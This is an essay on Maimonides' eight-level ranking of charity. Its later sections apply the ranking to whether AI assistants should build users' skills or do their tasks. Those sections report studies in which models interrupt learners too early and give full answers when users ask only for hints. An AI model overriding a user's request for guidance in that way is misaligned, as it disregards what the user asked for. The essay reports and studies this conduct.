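# Maimonides' Ranking of Charity and Whether AI Assistants Should Teach Users or Do Their Tasks

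## The eight levels of charity

Maimonides' eight levels of charity rank ways to help the poor, from a gift that the giver makes with sadness to aid after which a person no longer has to ask for help. Moses Maimonides, a Jewish jurist, philosopher and physician, drew up the ranking in Egypt in the late twelfth century as part of a code of Jewish law, and it remains one of the best-known Jewish texts on giving. The ranking concerns money and work, but people who design and use AI assistants now face a similar choice, since an assistant can help a person learn to do a task or do it for them.

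### Maimonides and his code

Moses ben Maimon, known in Hebrew by the acronym Rambam, lived from 1138 to 1204. (Many older books say he was born in 1135, but research now supports the later year, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Maimonides*.) He was born in Córdoba, Spain, and spent most of his adult life in Egypt, where he worked as a physician, treated Saladin, and came to lead the Jewish community of Cairo. About 1177 his brother David died in the Red Sea on a trading voyage for the family business, leaving Maimonides to look after David's widow and a young niece. In *Jewish Masterpiece*, an essay in the journal Sapir, Lieberman (2025) wonders whether that loss shaped the ranking. This is a guess, and the dates are tight. The online library Sefaria dates *Mishneh Torah, Gifts to the Poor*, the treatise that contains the ranking, to about 1176 to 1178, so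 Maimonides may have been partway through writing it when his brother died.

The treatise is part of the Mishneh Torah, a compendium of Jewish law in fourteen volumes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maimonides* credits the work with making him the leading rabbinic authority of his time. Until then, a reader looking for a law had to search the Talmud, the huge record of rabbinic debate, where rulings on one subject are scattered among discussions of others. Maimonides sorted the law by topic and stated it in short, plain Hebrew. He wrote in his *Introduction to Mishnah Torah* that he wanted a person to need no other book to learn any Jewish law.

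Maimonides placed the law of poverty in the volume on agriculture, between rules about crops. Jacob explains in *Poverty and tzedakah in Jewish law* that Maimonides was following the Mishnah, the oldest collection of rabbinic law. The Bible's first provisions for the poor are farming rules, such as leaving the corners of a field unharvested. The eight levels come in the tenth and last chapter, after the rules on harvests and on how much to give.

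### Tzedakah as a duty

Maimonides ranked forms of *tzedakah*, the Hebrew term for the duty in Jewish law to support people in need. Translators usually write "charity", which can mislead because charity in English is optional. *Tzedakah* shares a root with *tzedek*, "righteousness". Baker (2003), in *Eight Degrees of Charity*, defines it as a legal requirement to do right by another person by supporting him when he is in need. Maimonides opens the tenth chapter by asking for more care with *tzedakah* than with any other positive commandment, meaning a duty to act rather than to refrain.

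The seventh chapter sets out the terms of the duty. The giver must supply what the poor person lacks, such as clothes, household goods, or help with getting married. If a man used to ride a horse with a servant running ahead of him and then lost his money, the duty extends to a horse and a servant, but nobody has to make him rich. Giving a fifth of one's resources is best, a tenth is ordinary, and less than that is stingy. If someone refuses to give, a court can order him to pay, have him beaten, and take the sum from his property. When a stranger says he is hungry, people should feed him at once, without checking whether he is lying. Maimonides writes in his list of the commandments, *Sefer HaMitzvot, Positive Commandments 195*, that even someone who lives on charity must give a little to someone else.

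So the eight levels are a ranking of better and worse ways to do what the law already demands.

### The levels in order

Maimonides lists the levels from highest to lowest, but some English writers number them in reverse and call the highest level the eighth. The levels below follow the full translation on Sefaria (paragraphs 7 to 14 of the chapter).

1. The giver supports a Jew who has fallen into poverty with a gift or a loan, or enters into partnership with him, or finds him work, so as to strengthen his hand until he does not have to ask others for help. Maimonides cites Leviticus 25:35, "You shall support him", and takes the verse to mean support that comes before the person falls and becomes needy.
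2. The giver does not know who will receive the money, and the poor person does not know who gave it. The example is a secret chamber in the Temple in Jerusalem, where the righteous left donations and poor people of good family drew their living, both in secret. Giving to a communal charity fund comes close to this, provided the giver knows that the person in charge is trustworthy, wise and competent.
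3. The giver knows who will receive the money, but the poor person does not know who gave it. Great sages used to go about in secret and throw coins into the doorways of the poor. Maimonides recommends this method when the trustees of the charity fund are not behaving properly.
4. The poor person knows who gave the money, but the giver does not know who took it. Other sages tied coins in a sheet and slung it over their shoulders, so that the poor could come up behind and help themselves without embarrassment.
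5. The giver puts the money into the poor person's hand before he asks.
6. The giver does so after he asks.
7. The giver gives less than is fitting, but with a pleasant face.
8. The giver gives with sadness.

The examples come from older sources. The annotator of the Sefaria translation traces the coins in the doorway to a Talmudic story about Mar Ukva, who threw money under a poor neighbour's doorstep every day. One day the neighbour ran out to see who was leaving it, and Mar Ukva fled and hid in an oven that was still hot. He said afterwards that it was better to throw oneself into an oven than to embarrass another person in public. The sage with the coins over his shoulder was Rabbi Abba. Maimonides himself names Rabbi Chananya ben Tradyon as the model of a trustworthy fund manager. Rabbi Chananya once mixed up the money from two collections for the poor and covered any possible shortfall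 with his own money.

### How the ranking is built

Maimonides uses different criteria at different levels. The first level is highest because the recipient no longer needs to ask for charity. Levels two to four depend on whether the giver and recipient know who the other is. Maimonides ranks highest the case where neither knows the other, then the case where only the giver knows, then the case where only the recipient does. At levels five to eight, each knows the other. Levels five and six differ in whether the poor person had to ask, and levels seven and eight are distinguished by the amount given and the manner of giving.

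Below the highest level, Maimonides gives a reason only twice. He writes that giving when neither person knows the other is doing the commandment for its own sake, and that the coins in the sheet spare the poor embarrassment. Commentators have suggested reasons for the other levels. Tamari, in *Maimonides' Ladder of Tzedakah*, suggests that a giver who knows the recipient may enjoy a sense of power over him, perhaps without noticing it, and that this makes coins in a doorway less worthy than the Temple chamber. A recipient who knows who gave the money feels beholden and ashamed in the giver's presence. Sefaria's annotator adds that giving before being asked at least saves the poor person from having to humble himself by asking. Much of the list therefore ranks gifts by how much they embarrass the recipient.

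The first and highest level lacks the anonymity that Maimonides values in the next three, because a partner or an employer has to know whom he is dealing with. Siegel reports in *The Often-Neglected Rambam’s 8th (Lowest) Level of Tzedakah* that audiences asked to name the highest level sometimes answer with anonymity on both sides.

Maimonides defines the first level by the purpose of the help, which is to strengthen the person's hand until he need not ask, so even an outright gift can belong there. Money for a week's bread and money to buy back a lost market stall are both gifts, but only the money for the stall is likely to reach the first level. The job can be a kind of gift too. One translator has "finding him work", but Sefaria also carries a version with "make up some work for him", which suggests an employer who creates a job he might not otherwise have needed.

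Translation has obscured the two lowest levels. Baker renders the seventh as giving "gladly and with a smile" but omits that the gift is too small. This makes the ranking puzzling, because a cheerful giver ranks below someone who gives only after being asked. In the Hebrew, the cheerful giver gives less than is *ra'ui*, "fitting", which accounts for the lower rank. Maimonides uses the same word in the seventh chapter when he states how much the law requires.

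The eighth level is giving *be'etzev*, literally "with sadness". Baker translates the word as "unwillingly", as does Tamari, who combines the last three levels. Siegel finds "grudgingly" the most common translation and concludes from it that a grudging gift is still tzedakah, because the act fulfils the duty whatever the giver's mood. One of Siegel's students offered a kinder reading, in which the sadness is the giver's sympathy for the poor person's hard life.

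The sadness of level eight is probably sourness or a milder form of it, and I doubt that it means sympathy for the poor man. A few paragraphs earlier, Maimonides warns that a person who gives with a sour face and eyes on the ground destroys his own merit, even if he gives a thousand gold pieces. In the same passage he tells givers to commiserate with the poor man over his troubles, and he treats this as part of giving well, so he would hardly rank sympathy last. He does not state whether the gift at this level is the full amount. If it is, he thought a small gift given graciously was better than a proper one given without grace.

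### The fishing proverb

Many people sum up the first level with the proverb "Give a man a fish, and you feed him for a day ..." Lieberman calls this a caricature, and the proverb is not in Maimonides' text. Quote Investigator's *Give a Man a Fish, and You Feed Him for a Day* (2024) traces its earliest known form to *Mrs. Dymond*, an 1885 novel by Anne Thackeray Ritchie, and finds only weak support for the claim that it is an old saying from China or elsewhere.

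The idea that Maimonides put teaching at the top is older than the proverb. In 1826 *The Religious Intelligencer*, a periodical in New Haven, Connecticut, printed a paraphrase of the eight levels that included "teaching him a trade" among the forms of help at the highest. Maimonides himself lists a gift, a loan, a partnership and a job, but not lessons. Teaching could still qualify, since it can strengthen a person's hand as well as money can, and Tamari would count advice on budgeting and financial planning as first-level help today. But Maimonides does not contrast giving with teaching, as the proverb does. The poor man in his code may already know his trade and need capital or an employer, rather than the skill that the hungry man in the proverb lacks.

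### Two kinds of help from an AI assistant

When a user asks an AI assistant for a spreadsheet formula, the assistant can teach the user how to write it or simply supply it. Teaching is skill-building help, which is meant to leave the user more able to do the task without the assistant. Supplying the formula is substitution, in which the AI does the task and the user receives the result. Either could belong at Maimonides' first level, because his code places even a plain gift there if it ends the recipient's need to ask. Substitution is closer to the sixth level, where the giver hands over what the poor person asked for, if the user will need to ask again. Whether a given kind of AI help ends that need is partly a factual question, and the usual test is to measure unaided performance, which is how well a person does a task when the AI is not available.

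## Why ending the need to ask ranks highest

Maimonides covers the first level in one paragraph and barely argues for its rank. He lists four kinds of aid, states their purpose and quotes a verse. The evidence for why he ranked this aid above even the secret gifts in the Temple is mainly in the last two paragraphs of the same chapter and in his laws on lending. Later commentators disagree about what he meant, and some add reasons of their own.

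### The purpose clause

Maimonides lists the gift, the loan, the partnership and the job, then gives their purpose as *kedei lechazek et yado*, "in order to strengthen his hand", until the person does not need to ask others for help. Because this clause follows all four kinds of aid, it applies to the gift as much as to the job. Defenders of substitution can use this point. A loan that leaves the borrower asking again next month does not reach the first level.

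Some loans left borrowers worse off. In *The Laws Pertaining to Lenders and Borrowers*, also in the Mishneh Torah, Maimonides writes that a court lets a debtor who cannot repay keep food for thirty days, clothes for twelve months, a bed, his sandals and his *tefillin* (small leather boxes that Jewish men wear in prayer). A craftsman also keeps two of each of his tools. But a farmer loses his oxen, a donkey driver his donkey and a sailor his ship, even if he has no other living, because the law counts these as property, not tools. A farmer who borrowed to get through a bad year and then lost his oxen would soon have to ask for food.

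Maimonides says first-level aid should keep a person from coming to "need people" (*yitztarekh la-briyot*), and he repeats the phrase to the end of the chapter. He writes that a person should bear hardship rather than need people, and that a respected sage who becomes poor should take up even a degrading trade to avoid it. He warns that anyone who takes charity by fraud will come to need people before he dies. Maimonides evidently thought needing people was bad however kindly they give, and only the first level of charity ends that need. The next three levels make it less painful.

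### Whether a partnership outranks a gift

Tamari thinks the form of aid matters too. He reads Maimonides as listing the forms within the first level in ascending order, so an interest-free loan is better than a gift and a business partnership is better than either.

This order has good Talmudic support. In Sefaria's *Babylonian Talmud, Shabbat 63a*, Rabbi Abba reports Rabbi Simeon ben Lakish's saying that a lender is greater than someone who gives charity, and that someone who puts money into a common purse to go into business with the poor person is greater than both. Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, explained the order by shame. A borrower is ashamed because he benefits from the loan and the lender doesn't, whereas a partner has no reason for shame because both of them profit. Sefaria's annotator cites a later commentary, the *Siftei Cohen*, that also prefers partnership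 to the other kinds of help. The blog *Coffee Shop Rabbi* reads Maimonides as Tamari does, and points out that a partner takes on risk and stays involved in the venture.

As a reading of Maimonides, though, Tamari's order doesn't fit the fourth item, finding the person work, which comes after partnership in the Hebrew and is missing from Tamari's translation. If merit rose along the list, a job would outrank a partnership, which neither the Talmudic saying nor Rashi's comment supports. Maimonides also put the gift, the loan and the partnership together in one of his eight levels, when he could have given each its own, as the Talmud does.

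Rabbi Yechiel Michel Epstein noticed the same thing in the late nineteenth century. In his code of Jewish law, excerpted in Sefaria's *Aruch HaShulchan, The Laws of Tzedakah, 249:14-15*, he asks why Maimonides and two later codes leave out the Talmud's special praise for partnership. Epstein's answer is that nothing is higher than a partnership formed purely to support a poor man, but that most people go into business to make a living, and this is not tzedakah at all. He concludes that Maimonides set partnership level with the loan. (The English translation on Sefaria skips this argument.)

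Rabbi Abraham Isaac Kook viewed the partner's profit more favorably. In his comment on the Talmudic saying, which appears in Yeshiva.co's *Partnership between Benefit and Morality*, he observes that people tend to associate morality with a heavy feeling and avoid what causes them pain. He thought this association hindered the spread of goodness, so an arrangement that helps the poor and also pays the helper has some merit.

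Tamari's order makes sense for a giver who could end a person's need in several ways and wants to choose the least embarrassing one. But the order does not determine whether the aid reaches the first level. A generous partnership in a failing shop, for example, may help a poor man less than an outright gift that clears his debts.

In *Climbing Rambam's Ladder*, Jacobs (2008), a rabbi who writes on Judaism and social justice, considers the eight-level scheme Maimonides' own innovation, although Maimonides took some of the kinds of giving from older sources. Jacobs also credits him with creating a separate category of tzedakah aimed at self-sufficiency. The Talmud had ranked lenders and partners above those who give alms. Maimonides added the purpose of self-sufficiency, which allowed him to include gifts in the highest level too.

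### Sparing the shame of asking

Maimonides comes closest to explaining the first level in his laws on lending. He writes that lending to a poor person is a greater commandment than giving charity to one who asks, because the borrower has not yet had to ask for charity. He compares lending only with charity given on request, which is his sixth level.

Maimonides does not use the word "shame" in that sentence, but he comes close in his list of the commandments. He explains there that asking is less painful for a person who has already had to ask openly than for one who never has, and that the second person needs help so that his situation does not become known. Sefaria's *Sefer HaChinukh, Commandment 66*, part of a medieval work that also goes through the commandments one by one, says explicitly that once everybody knows a man is in difficulty, he no longer dreads the embarrassment as much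 as someone who has not yet been through it. A small loan may keep the person who has not yet been through it from ever having to beg.

The rabbis took this so seriously that they allowed deception. In a Talmudic passage on Sefaria, when a man has nothing but refuses charity, the managers of a charity fund offer him the money as a loan and afterwards turn it into a gift. They even ask for collateral so that he believes the loan is real. Maimonides adopts a version of the rule in his seventh chapter, telling givers to trick such a person by calling the charity a present or a loan.

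A real loan can embarrass the borrower later. If a lender knows that his debtor cannot pay, Maimonides forbids him to demand the money or even to walk past the debtor, because seeing the lender might frighten or shame the debtor.

Shame cannot explain the whole ranking, however. A poor man who took money from the secret chamber in the Temple did not have to face a giver, and nobody knew whose money he had. A man with a new job has to face his employer every morning. If Maimonides had cared only about embarrassment, he might well have ranked the chamber first. But a man who relied on it had to go back when the money ran out.

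### Holding a person up before he falls

Maimonides attaches Leviticus 25:35 to the first level and reads it as a call to help before the person falls. An old rabbinic comment in Sefaria's *Sifra on Leviticus 25:35* gives a practical reason for acting early by comparing the person to a load on a donkey. One man can steady the load while it is still on the animal's back, but once it has fallen, five men cannot put it back up. Rashi repeats the comparison in his commentary, translated in Sefaria's *Parashat Behar*, and tells the helper to act from the moment the person's hand begins to slip.

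The argument for this ranking is as much about cost as kindness. A small loan made in time might save a business that a much larger sum could not restart once it had failed.

Maimonides seems to contradict himself here, because he starts with a Jew who has become poor and ends with support given before someone falls into poverty. Jacobs shows that translators handle this differently. Some write that the person "will no longer need help", which suits someone already poor, and others that he "will not come to need help", which suits someone who is still managing but at risk. The choice affects who gets help, because a donor who follows the second wording could spend everything on shopkeepers having a bad year and nothing on families who have been poor for generations.

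The passage on lending suggests a way to reconcile the two halves. Maimonides calls the borrower a poor man but says he has not yet had to ask. A person can therefore be poor without having fallen, if falling means being reduced to asking. On this reading, the first level is for someone who has run out of money, or is running out, but has not yet asked for alms. The purpose clause can still cover someone who already begs and could stop.

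The verse supports the argument for early help less than it first appears to, because Maimonides also quotes it elsewhere for the whole duty of tzedakah. In *Sefer HaMitzvot*, on Sefaria, he lists it with two other verses and writes that all three share one purpose, to help poor people as much as they require. The argument depends on how he explains the verse in the eight-level scheme, and on the rabbinic comparison behind that explanation.

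### The community's burden and its givers

Near the end of the chapter, Maimonides tells people not to depend on the community. He quotes the rabbis' advice to make the Sabbath like a weekday, without its good food and other small luxuries, rather than need other people's help. In the last paragraph, he promises that someone who qualifies for charity but lives a hard life to avoid troubling the public will not die before he supports others from his own means.

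These instructions are for the poor rather than the giver. But a person with no work or capital cannot follow them by willpower alone, and first-level aid gives him the means to do so.

Communal funds in Maimonides' city did not have much to spare. The historian Mark Cohen studied the Cairo Geniza, a medieval synagogue's store of discarded papers, including letters from the poor and lists of people receiving alms. In his *Introduction* to a set of essays on poor relief, Cohen (2005) reports that the Jewish community gave each adult four loaves of bread a week. An estimate for a somewhat later period puts the minimum for a poor person in Muslim Cairo at about two loaves a day, so the ration covered less than a third of that minimum. The community also gave out some cash for other food. Because funds were limited, each person who stopped needing bread left more for the rest.

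Lieberman also argues that Maimonides wanted to make sure there would always be enough givers. The Geniza papers describe certain people as "one of the givers and not one of the takers", a phrase Lieberman takes from Cohen's research for *Poverty and Charity in the Jewish Community of Medieval Egypt* (2006). When a merchant lost his cargo and then his business, the community had to feed him without the money he used to give. A loan or partnership that let him earn a living again protected everyone who depended on him.

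Lieberman connects this to Maimonides' order of giving, which puts relatives first, then the poor of one's household, then those of one's city, then those of other cities. (The essay cites 7:3, but the rule is in 7:13.) Lieberman sees a network in this order, in which people who know each other through family and trade can notice who is in trouble and help.

Maimonides does not give this reason himself, but some historical evidence makes it plausible that he had Cairo's needs in mind. According to the Jewish Standard's *The brothers Maimonides*, several charity rulings in the Mishneh Torah had puzzled commentators because they did not follow from the Talmud, and Cohen found that these rulings matched what the Cairo community did. This does not show that the first level is one of those rulings, and the Talmudic saying about lenders and partners already accounts for part of that level.

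Lieberman admits that this reason has an odd implication. If the aim is to keep givers giving, a community might support Elon Musk after a fall in Tesla's share price. Maimonides could have objected that the duty of tzedakah does not extend to making anyone rich. Jewish law also requires even people who live on charity to give a little, so it divides givers from takers less sharply than the Geniza phrase does.

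### The worth of work

Maimonides praises sages who worked with their hands. Some chopped wood, carried beams or drew water for gardens, and others worked iron or made charcoal. They asked nothing from the community and refused gifts. He writes that it is better to skin animal carcasses than to tell people "I am a great sage" or "I am a priest" and expect them to provide. Sefaria's annotator names some of the workers: Rav Huna drew water, Rav Sheshet hauled beams and Rabbi Yehoshua worked in charcoal. Maimonides believed that Hillel chopped wood, although the Talmud describes him only as earning a meagre living by physical labour.

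Maimonides admired the sages who refused gifts and lived on what they earned, which is a sign that he valued work for more than its results. An unrequested gift would have spared them the shame of asking, and if it came from a rich admirer, it would also have cost the communal fund nothing.

He is harsher in *Mishneh Torah, The Laws of Torah Study 3:10*, where he writes that anyone who decides to study Torah, do no work and live on charity profanes God's name and disgraces the Torah. Some of this severity applies only to scholars, because Maimonides thought it wrong to profit from religious learning. A modern commentary from Yeshivat Har Etzion, a religious college in Israel, also connects his objection to the humble life he expected of scholars. But the paragraph about the working sages opens with a rule for everybody, and Maimonides brings in the sages as the hardest case, to show that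 if even a famous scholar should skin carcasses, an ordinary man should too.

A paragraph earlier, Maimonides recommends giving household work to poor people and orphans instead of keeping slaves. The householder gets the work done, and the poor share in his wealth.

The worth of work fits the text less well than the other reasons for ranking the first level highest. A gift can count as first-level help, and Maimonides does not require the recipient to earn anything afterwards. He may not have thought it necessary to state such a requirement, because most gifts in twelfth-century Cairo could have ended the need to ask only by getting the recipient back to work.

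### People who were born poor

Lieberman holds that the first level is for people who have become poor. Historians distinguish the structurally poor, who are born into poverty and have great trouble getting out, from the conjuncturally poor, who fall into it through an accident or other misfortune. Lieberman takes Maimonides' description of a Jew who "has fallen into poverty" to mean the second group. In a society where everyone had a station, the community's task was to keep people in theirs. It gave gifts to the structurally poor and used loans and partnerships to restore the conjuncturally poor to their station.

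Cohen's research gives this some support. Most of the petitioners in the Geniza were working poor or had been well off before a setback. Cohen also notes that no one in the Middle Ages believed charity could end poverty for good, so a plan to raise a whole class of people out of it would have been out of place in the code.

However, Lieberman's division is too simple. The essay names a loan and a partnership as the two ways to restore someone to a former position, but Maimonides begins his list with a gift. His highest rank therefore also includes the gift, which Lieberman assigns to the structurally poor.

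Epstein applied the level to young people who had probably always been poor and so had no earlier position to go back to. He praised societies in many towns in his day that placed the sons of poor Jewish families with craftsmen, and called this a very great thing. The English version on Sefaria has "employers", but the Hebrew *ba'alei melakhot* means craftsmen, so he was most likely describing apprenticeships. Epstein wrote some seven centuries after Maimonides and cannot prove what Maimonides intended, but he read the purpose clause in its natural sense, and a boy who learns a trade may never have to ask for charity.

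Jacobs leaves the question open because Maimonides wrote about one person in trouble and did not discuss poverty across a society. She would use the text for both groups.

Jacobs also discusses the word "Jew" in the first level, which many modern readers find difficult and some translators leave out. But Maimonides requires support for poor gentiles alongside poor Jews, for the sake of peace, and the verse he quotes mentions the *ger*, a resident outsider who in biblical times could not own land. She concludes that he recognised a special responsibility towards other Jews and a wider one towards anyone vulnerable.

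### Training, and jobs that do not pay enough

Jacobs also notes that Maimonides' list leaves out training. Several modern versions of the first level, including one in a children's book, describe it as teaching people to look after themselves. She suspects these versions imply that poor people's main problem is that they cannot or will not work. Training alone does not guarantee a job, and a trained person who cannot find one still has to ask for help.

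An apprenticeship of the kind Epstein praised avoids this difficulty, because the boy learns the trade in a workshop that already has a use for him. Lieberman would also count professional training as first-level help today, because he thinks people now have a better chance of rising above the position they were born into. Either kind of training satisfies the purpose clause only if it leads to a living.

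A job can also fail to end the need to ask. Jacobs writes that Maimonides' scheme assumes a job, a loan or a partnership will lift a person out of poverty. She asks what happens if the job pays only the minimum wage and the worker still depends on emergency food, or if someone borrows to open a convenience store and the city then subsidises a large chain store next door. The worker in her first example has what Maimonides recommended and still has to ask. Someone whose whole occupation disappears would have the same problem.

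Jacobs gives a political answer, citing Yaakov Ariel, an Israeli rabbi who divides tzedakah into each person's duty to give and the state's duty to end poverty. Individuals can find someone a job or lend them money, but only a government can create the conditions in which such help is enough. Maimonides, whose community had no state, addressed the individual giver.

### When a person should take charity

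In the paragraph after the woodchopping sages, the last of the treatise, Maimonides says that people who cannot live without charity must accept it, such as an old man, a sick man or a man in great suffering. If such a person is too proud to take charity, Maimonides writes, he is like someone who sheds blood, except that the life he is guilty of taking is his own, and his hardship earns him nothing but sin.

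The same paragraph contains the promise to the person who lives a hard life to avoid burdening the community. Maimonides treats independence as worth considerable discomfort but not death, so he praises a poor man for refusing aid if he can survive without it and condemns him if he can't.

Help at the first level isn't possible for everyone. An old man with no savings will need others to provide his food for the rest of his life, and no loan or job will change that. Maimonides does not treat such support as a failure. He counts feeding one's parents as tzedakah, and calls it a great tzedakah because relatives come first. He does not require that the parents eventually support themselves.

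The duty in 7:3 to give a particular person what he lacks, which Maimonides takes from Deuteronomy 15:8, also limits the ranking. A man without a coat needs a coat, and advice on household budgeting does not meet that need, even though Tamari would place it at the first level. The ranking does not justify withholding lower forms of help while working out a better one, especially from a hungry stranger.

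### The five reasons

There are separate reasons for ranking aid that ends a person's need to ask above every other kind, and a helper can satisfy some of them but not others.

1. It spares the person the shame of having to ask.
2. It stops a fall early, when help is cheaper and more likely to work.
3. It relieves the community of a continuing cost.
4. It keeps up the number of people who can help others.
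5. It lets the person live by his own work, which Maimonides valued for itself.

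## The case for building the user's skill

A person who learns to do a task can earn a living by it and help others with it after the helper is gone, which someone who receives only the result cannot do. Two of the reasons for ranking the first level of charity highest, that work has worth and that people who can support themselves can also give, therefore favour help that builds skill. Researchers who make this case for AI assistants usually begin with the example of a good mentor.

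### The mentor who stops answering

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ask the reader to imagine mentoring a student who brings a coding problem. The mentor walks through the solution, but the student keeps coming back with new problems. Eventually the mentor realises that the student is learning to rely on help instead of learning to code, and talks to the student about practice and persistence. Liu and colleagues argue that the best collaborators balance helping with a person's independence and know when not to help.

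Current assistants answer almost any question at once and rarely refuse except for safety reasons. Liu and colleagues call them short-term collaborators because they are very helpful in the moment but do not account for how their help affects the person over time.

The mentor in the story helps with the first problem, and probably should. The trouble appears only over several requests, so an assistant that treats each request separately would miss it.

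Liu and colleagues argue that a skill can be worth learning even when a machine can do the task. A calculator can add fractions, but a student who never masters fractions cannot go on to algebra. In their randomised trials, people who had used an AI did worse on average once it was gone. The researchers suspect that people who never work alone also don't learn what they are capable of, which makes them quicker to give up.

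Brian Christian, one of the paper's authors, had already argued more generally in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025) that true care includes empowering people "to no longer need care". This is very close to the purpose Maimonides gives for the first level. Christian also wants care to leave people able to look after each other, much as the Cairo community needed its recipients of charity to become givers again.

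One of Christian's examples is "The Veldt", Ray Bradbury's 1950 story about a house that does everything for a family. The father removes the machine that paints pictures because he wants his son to learn to paint. The boy replies that he doesn't want to do anything but look, listen and smell. Christian acknowledges that care at the end of life cannot aim at independence in the same way, and Maimonides made a similar allowance for the old man who has to live on charity.

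### How assistants help now

Assistants may give instant answers partly because of how developers train them. Christian describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Workers choose which of two replies they prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to produce replies that such workers would rate highly. A worker comparing two answers to a spreadsheet question can judge which is more useful today, but cannot see whether the user will manage the next spreadsheet alone.

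In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how readily models step in. A small language model played a student working on mathematics problems, faulty code and brain teasers. A second model played the teacher, reading the student's reasoning fifty characters at a time and deciding whether to interrupt. The four models they tried as teachers interrupted in 90% of cases, on average before the student was a fifth of the way through. One of them, GPT-5.2, interrupted on 98% of the problems the student would have solved alone.

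The researchers then had people play the teacher on thirty of the brain teasers. The people interrupted in 74% of cases, about three quarters of the way through, while the models interrupted in 94%, about a quarter of the way through. When they interrupted, the models revealed the full solution 14.2% of the time and the people 5.4%. People sometimes told the student that the reasoning was going well, which the models never did.

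This is good evidence that the models help too early, but it can't show that they harm learners. The student was a program, so it couldn't lose motivation, and the 50 human teachers were recruited online and saw only brain teasers.

In another version of the test, the models were given the student's whole solution, and whether it was right, before deciding whether to interrupt. They then interrupted less than 3% of the time when the student would have succeeded, so they were able to hold back when they had this information. A mentor who has worked with a student for months often has a fair idea of whether the student will succeed, but an assistant meeting a new user has almost none.

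Holding back is not enough to make an assistant a mentor. A good mentor expects the student to leave, but holding back can serve other aims. *When not to help* (2025) presents a framework that aims to help AI systems decide when to keep quiet, so that they don't overwhelm users with advice and users stay engaged for longer. An assistant could follow this framework for years without the user becoming any more able to work alone.

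### Why a Socratic mode is a partial remedy

An obvious remedy is a Socratic mode, in which the assistant asks questions and gives hints. Liu and colleagues think such measures might help a little but call them "band-aids", because people are still tempted to hand over their thinking to AI. A user can turn the hints off when the work gets hard, or open a different assistant. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, 61% of the people with access to an AI reported using it mainly to get answers.

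They are less dismissive later in the paper, where they call it an important open question whether a Socratic AI could keep the benefits of help without making people give up sooner. The two passages are consistent if they object to relying on the user to choose hints every time, rather than to the hints themselves, which may work.

Students in *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (2026) wanted an AI that would give feedback and withhold the solution, but 48 of 49 described what they encountered as replacement. Even for people who want hints, though, they can be harder to accept in practice. Novices who tried an entrepreneurship-coaching system, described in *AI That Helps Us Help Each Other* (2025), often expected immediate answers because they were used to ChatGPT, and the system's diagnostic questions surprised them. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) mentions a small study in which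 most users of a Socratic chatbot disengaged.

An AI assistant may give the answer even when a user asks only for hints. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on several behaviours, including whether they encourage learning when a user asks for guidance without a direct answer. Each reply starts with ten points and loses seven for giving the answer and four for asking no guiding questions. In one test, a simulated statistics student asked for help working out why a measure of fit kept falling, without a direct explanation. Claude 3 Haiku explained it directly and scored zero, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model from the same company, suggested a small experiment and scored ten. Developers can evidently fix this failure, though users still have to ask for guidance instead of an answer.

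### Surroundings that invite practice

The philosopher Avigail Ferdman doubts that most people will ask to be taught. *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (Ferdman, 2025) argues that whether people develop their abilities depends heavily on their surroundings, so it is a mistake to blame the loss of those abilities on a lack of individual effort.

The argument starts from the claim that people become skilled by practising for a long time, making mistakes and adjusting. They usually also need a mentor to teach them how to do the work and why it is worth doing well. Surroundings matter because they encourage some activities more than others, as a library encourages reading. Ferdman calls an environment "capacity-hostile" when it narrows people's opportunities to develop and use their capacities. The problem is worst when the environment also discourages them from making up the loss elsewhere.

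These are broad capacities to know and reason, form relationships, create, and exert the will. Ferdman singles out the will because developing any of the others takes effort. A tool that can always take over removes many of the occasions for that effort.

Ferdman's main example is an assistant that plans a person's day and, gradually, their life. It takes over the small decisions that people use as practice for large ones. A good mentor eventually steps back, but the assistant remains available for every decision. Users can ask it to make them less dependent, but Ferdman expects only "virtuous superheroes", a phrase borrowed from another philosopher, to do so. Ferdman therefore wants designers to present assistants as tools for practice and to guide users away from them over time.

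In the argument from mentoring, a mentor looks for the point at which a student has asked for help too often. In Ferdman's account there may be no such point, because each request can be sensible even when the person's surroundings as a whole give them little chance to practise.

Ferdman accepts that losing some skills, such as basket-weaving and coding, does no harm, and that some automation, such as the washing machine, just spares people drudgery. Writing spreadsheet formulas is surely closer to coding than to wisdom about how to live, so this argument gives little reason to protect that skill for its own sake. It gives more reason to protect the judgement people exercise while writing formulas, such as noticing that a total looks too low.

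The argument is also a problem for AI tutors. If people learn to value a skill from others who have it, preferably in person, then an assistant that gives excellent hints does only part of a mentor's job. Ferdman would accept assistants as an interim step towards independence, provided they also encourage people to spend time with one another. The paper offers no measurements of its own, and most of its claims about assistants concern what they could do to people who rely on them too much.

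### Four answers to one request

Suppose a junior analyst at a retail chain asks an assistant to repair a spreadsheet formula. The formula looks up each product's price in a table in cells F2 to G50. It works in row 2, but when she copied it down the column, the spreadsheet moved the reference to the table down too. By row 10 the formula is searching F10 to G58, so it misses the first eight products and returns an error if the row contains one of them.

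The assistant could answer in four ways, modelled on the four forms of aid at Maimonides' highest level.

1. Gift: the assistant supplies a finished formula, with dollar signs that fix the table in place. She pastes it in and can reuse it next month.
2. Loan: the assistant gives hints and withdraws them over time, which is scaffolding. It first asks her to compare the formulas in rows 2 and 10. When another formula breaks, it only suggests checking the references, and the time after that it lets her try alone.
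3. Partnership: the analyst finds the missing prices and decides what the report should show for a product that has none. The assistant writes the formula, and she tests it on a few products whose prices she knows.
4. Work: the assistant sets her a task slightly harder than the last one she managed, such as building next month's price sheet, and looks at it when she has finished.

This mapping is an illustration and not a claim that Maimonides made. The comparison strains in several places.

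Giving her the formula only does the task for her, but it may end her need to ask about this sheet. If the company adds a product in row 51, she will have to ask again. A better formula would search all of columns F and G, so it would keep working as products were added, but it wouldn't teach her anything either.

A borrower gets the full sum at the start and repays it later, while the analyst gets only a hint and owes nothing. The main similarity is that both kinds of help are temporary and can end at the wrong time. An assistant that withdrew its hints on a fixed schedule could leave her without help before she can do the work alone, like a lender demanding money that the debtor does not have.

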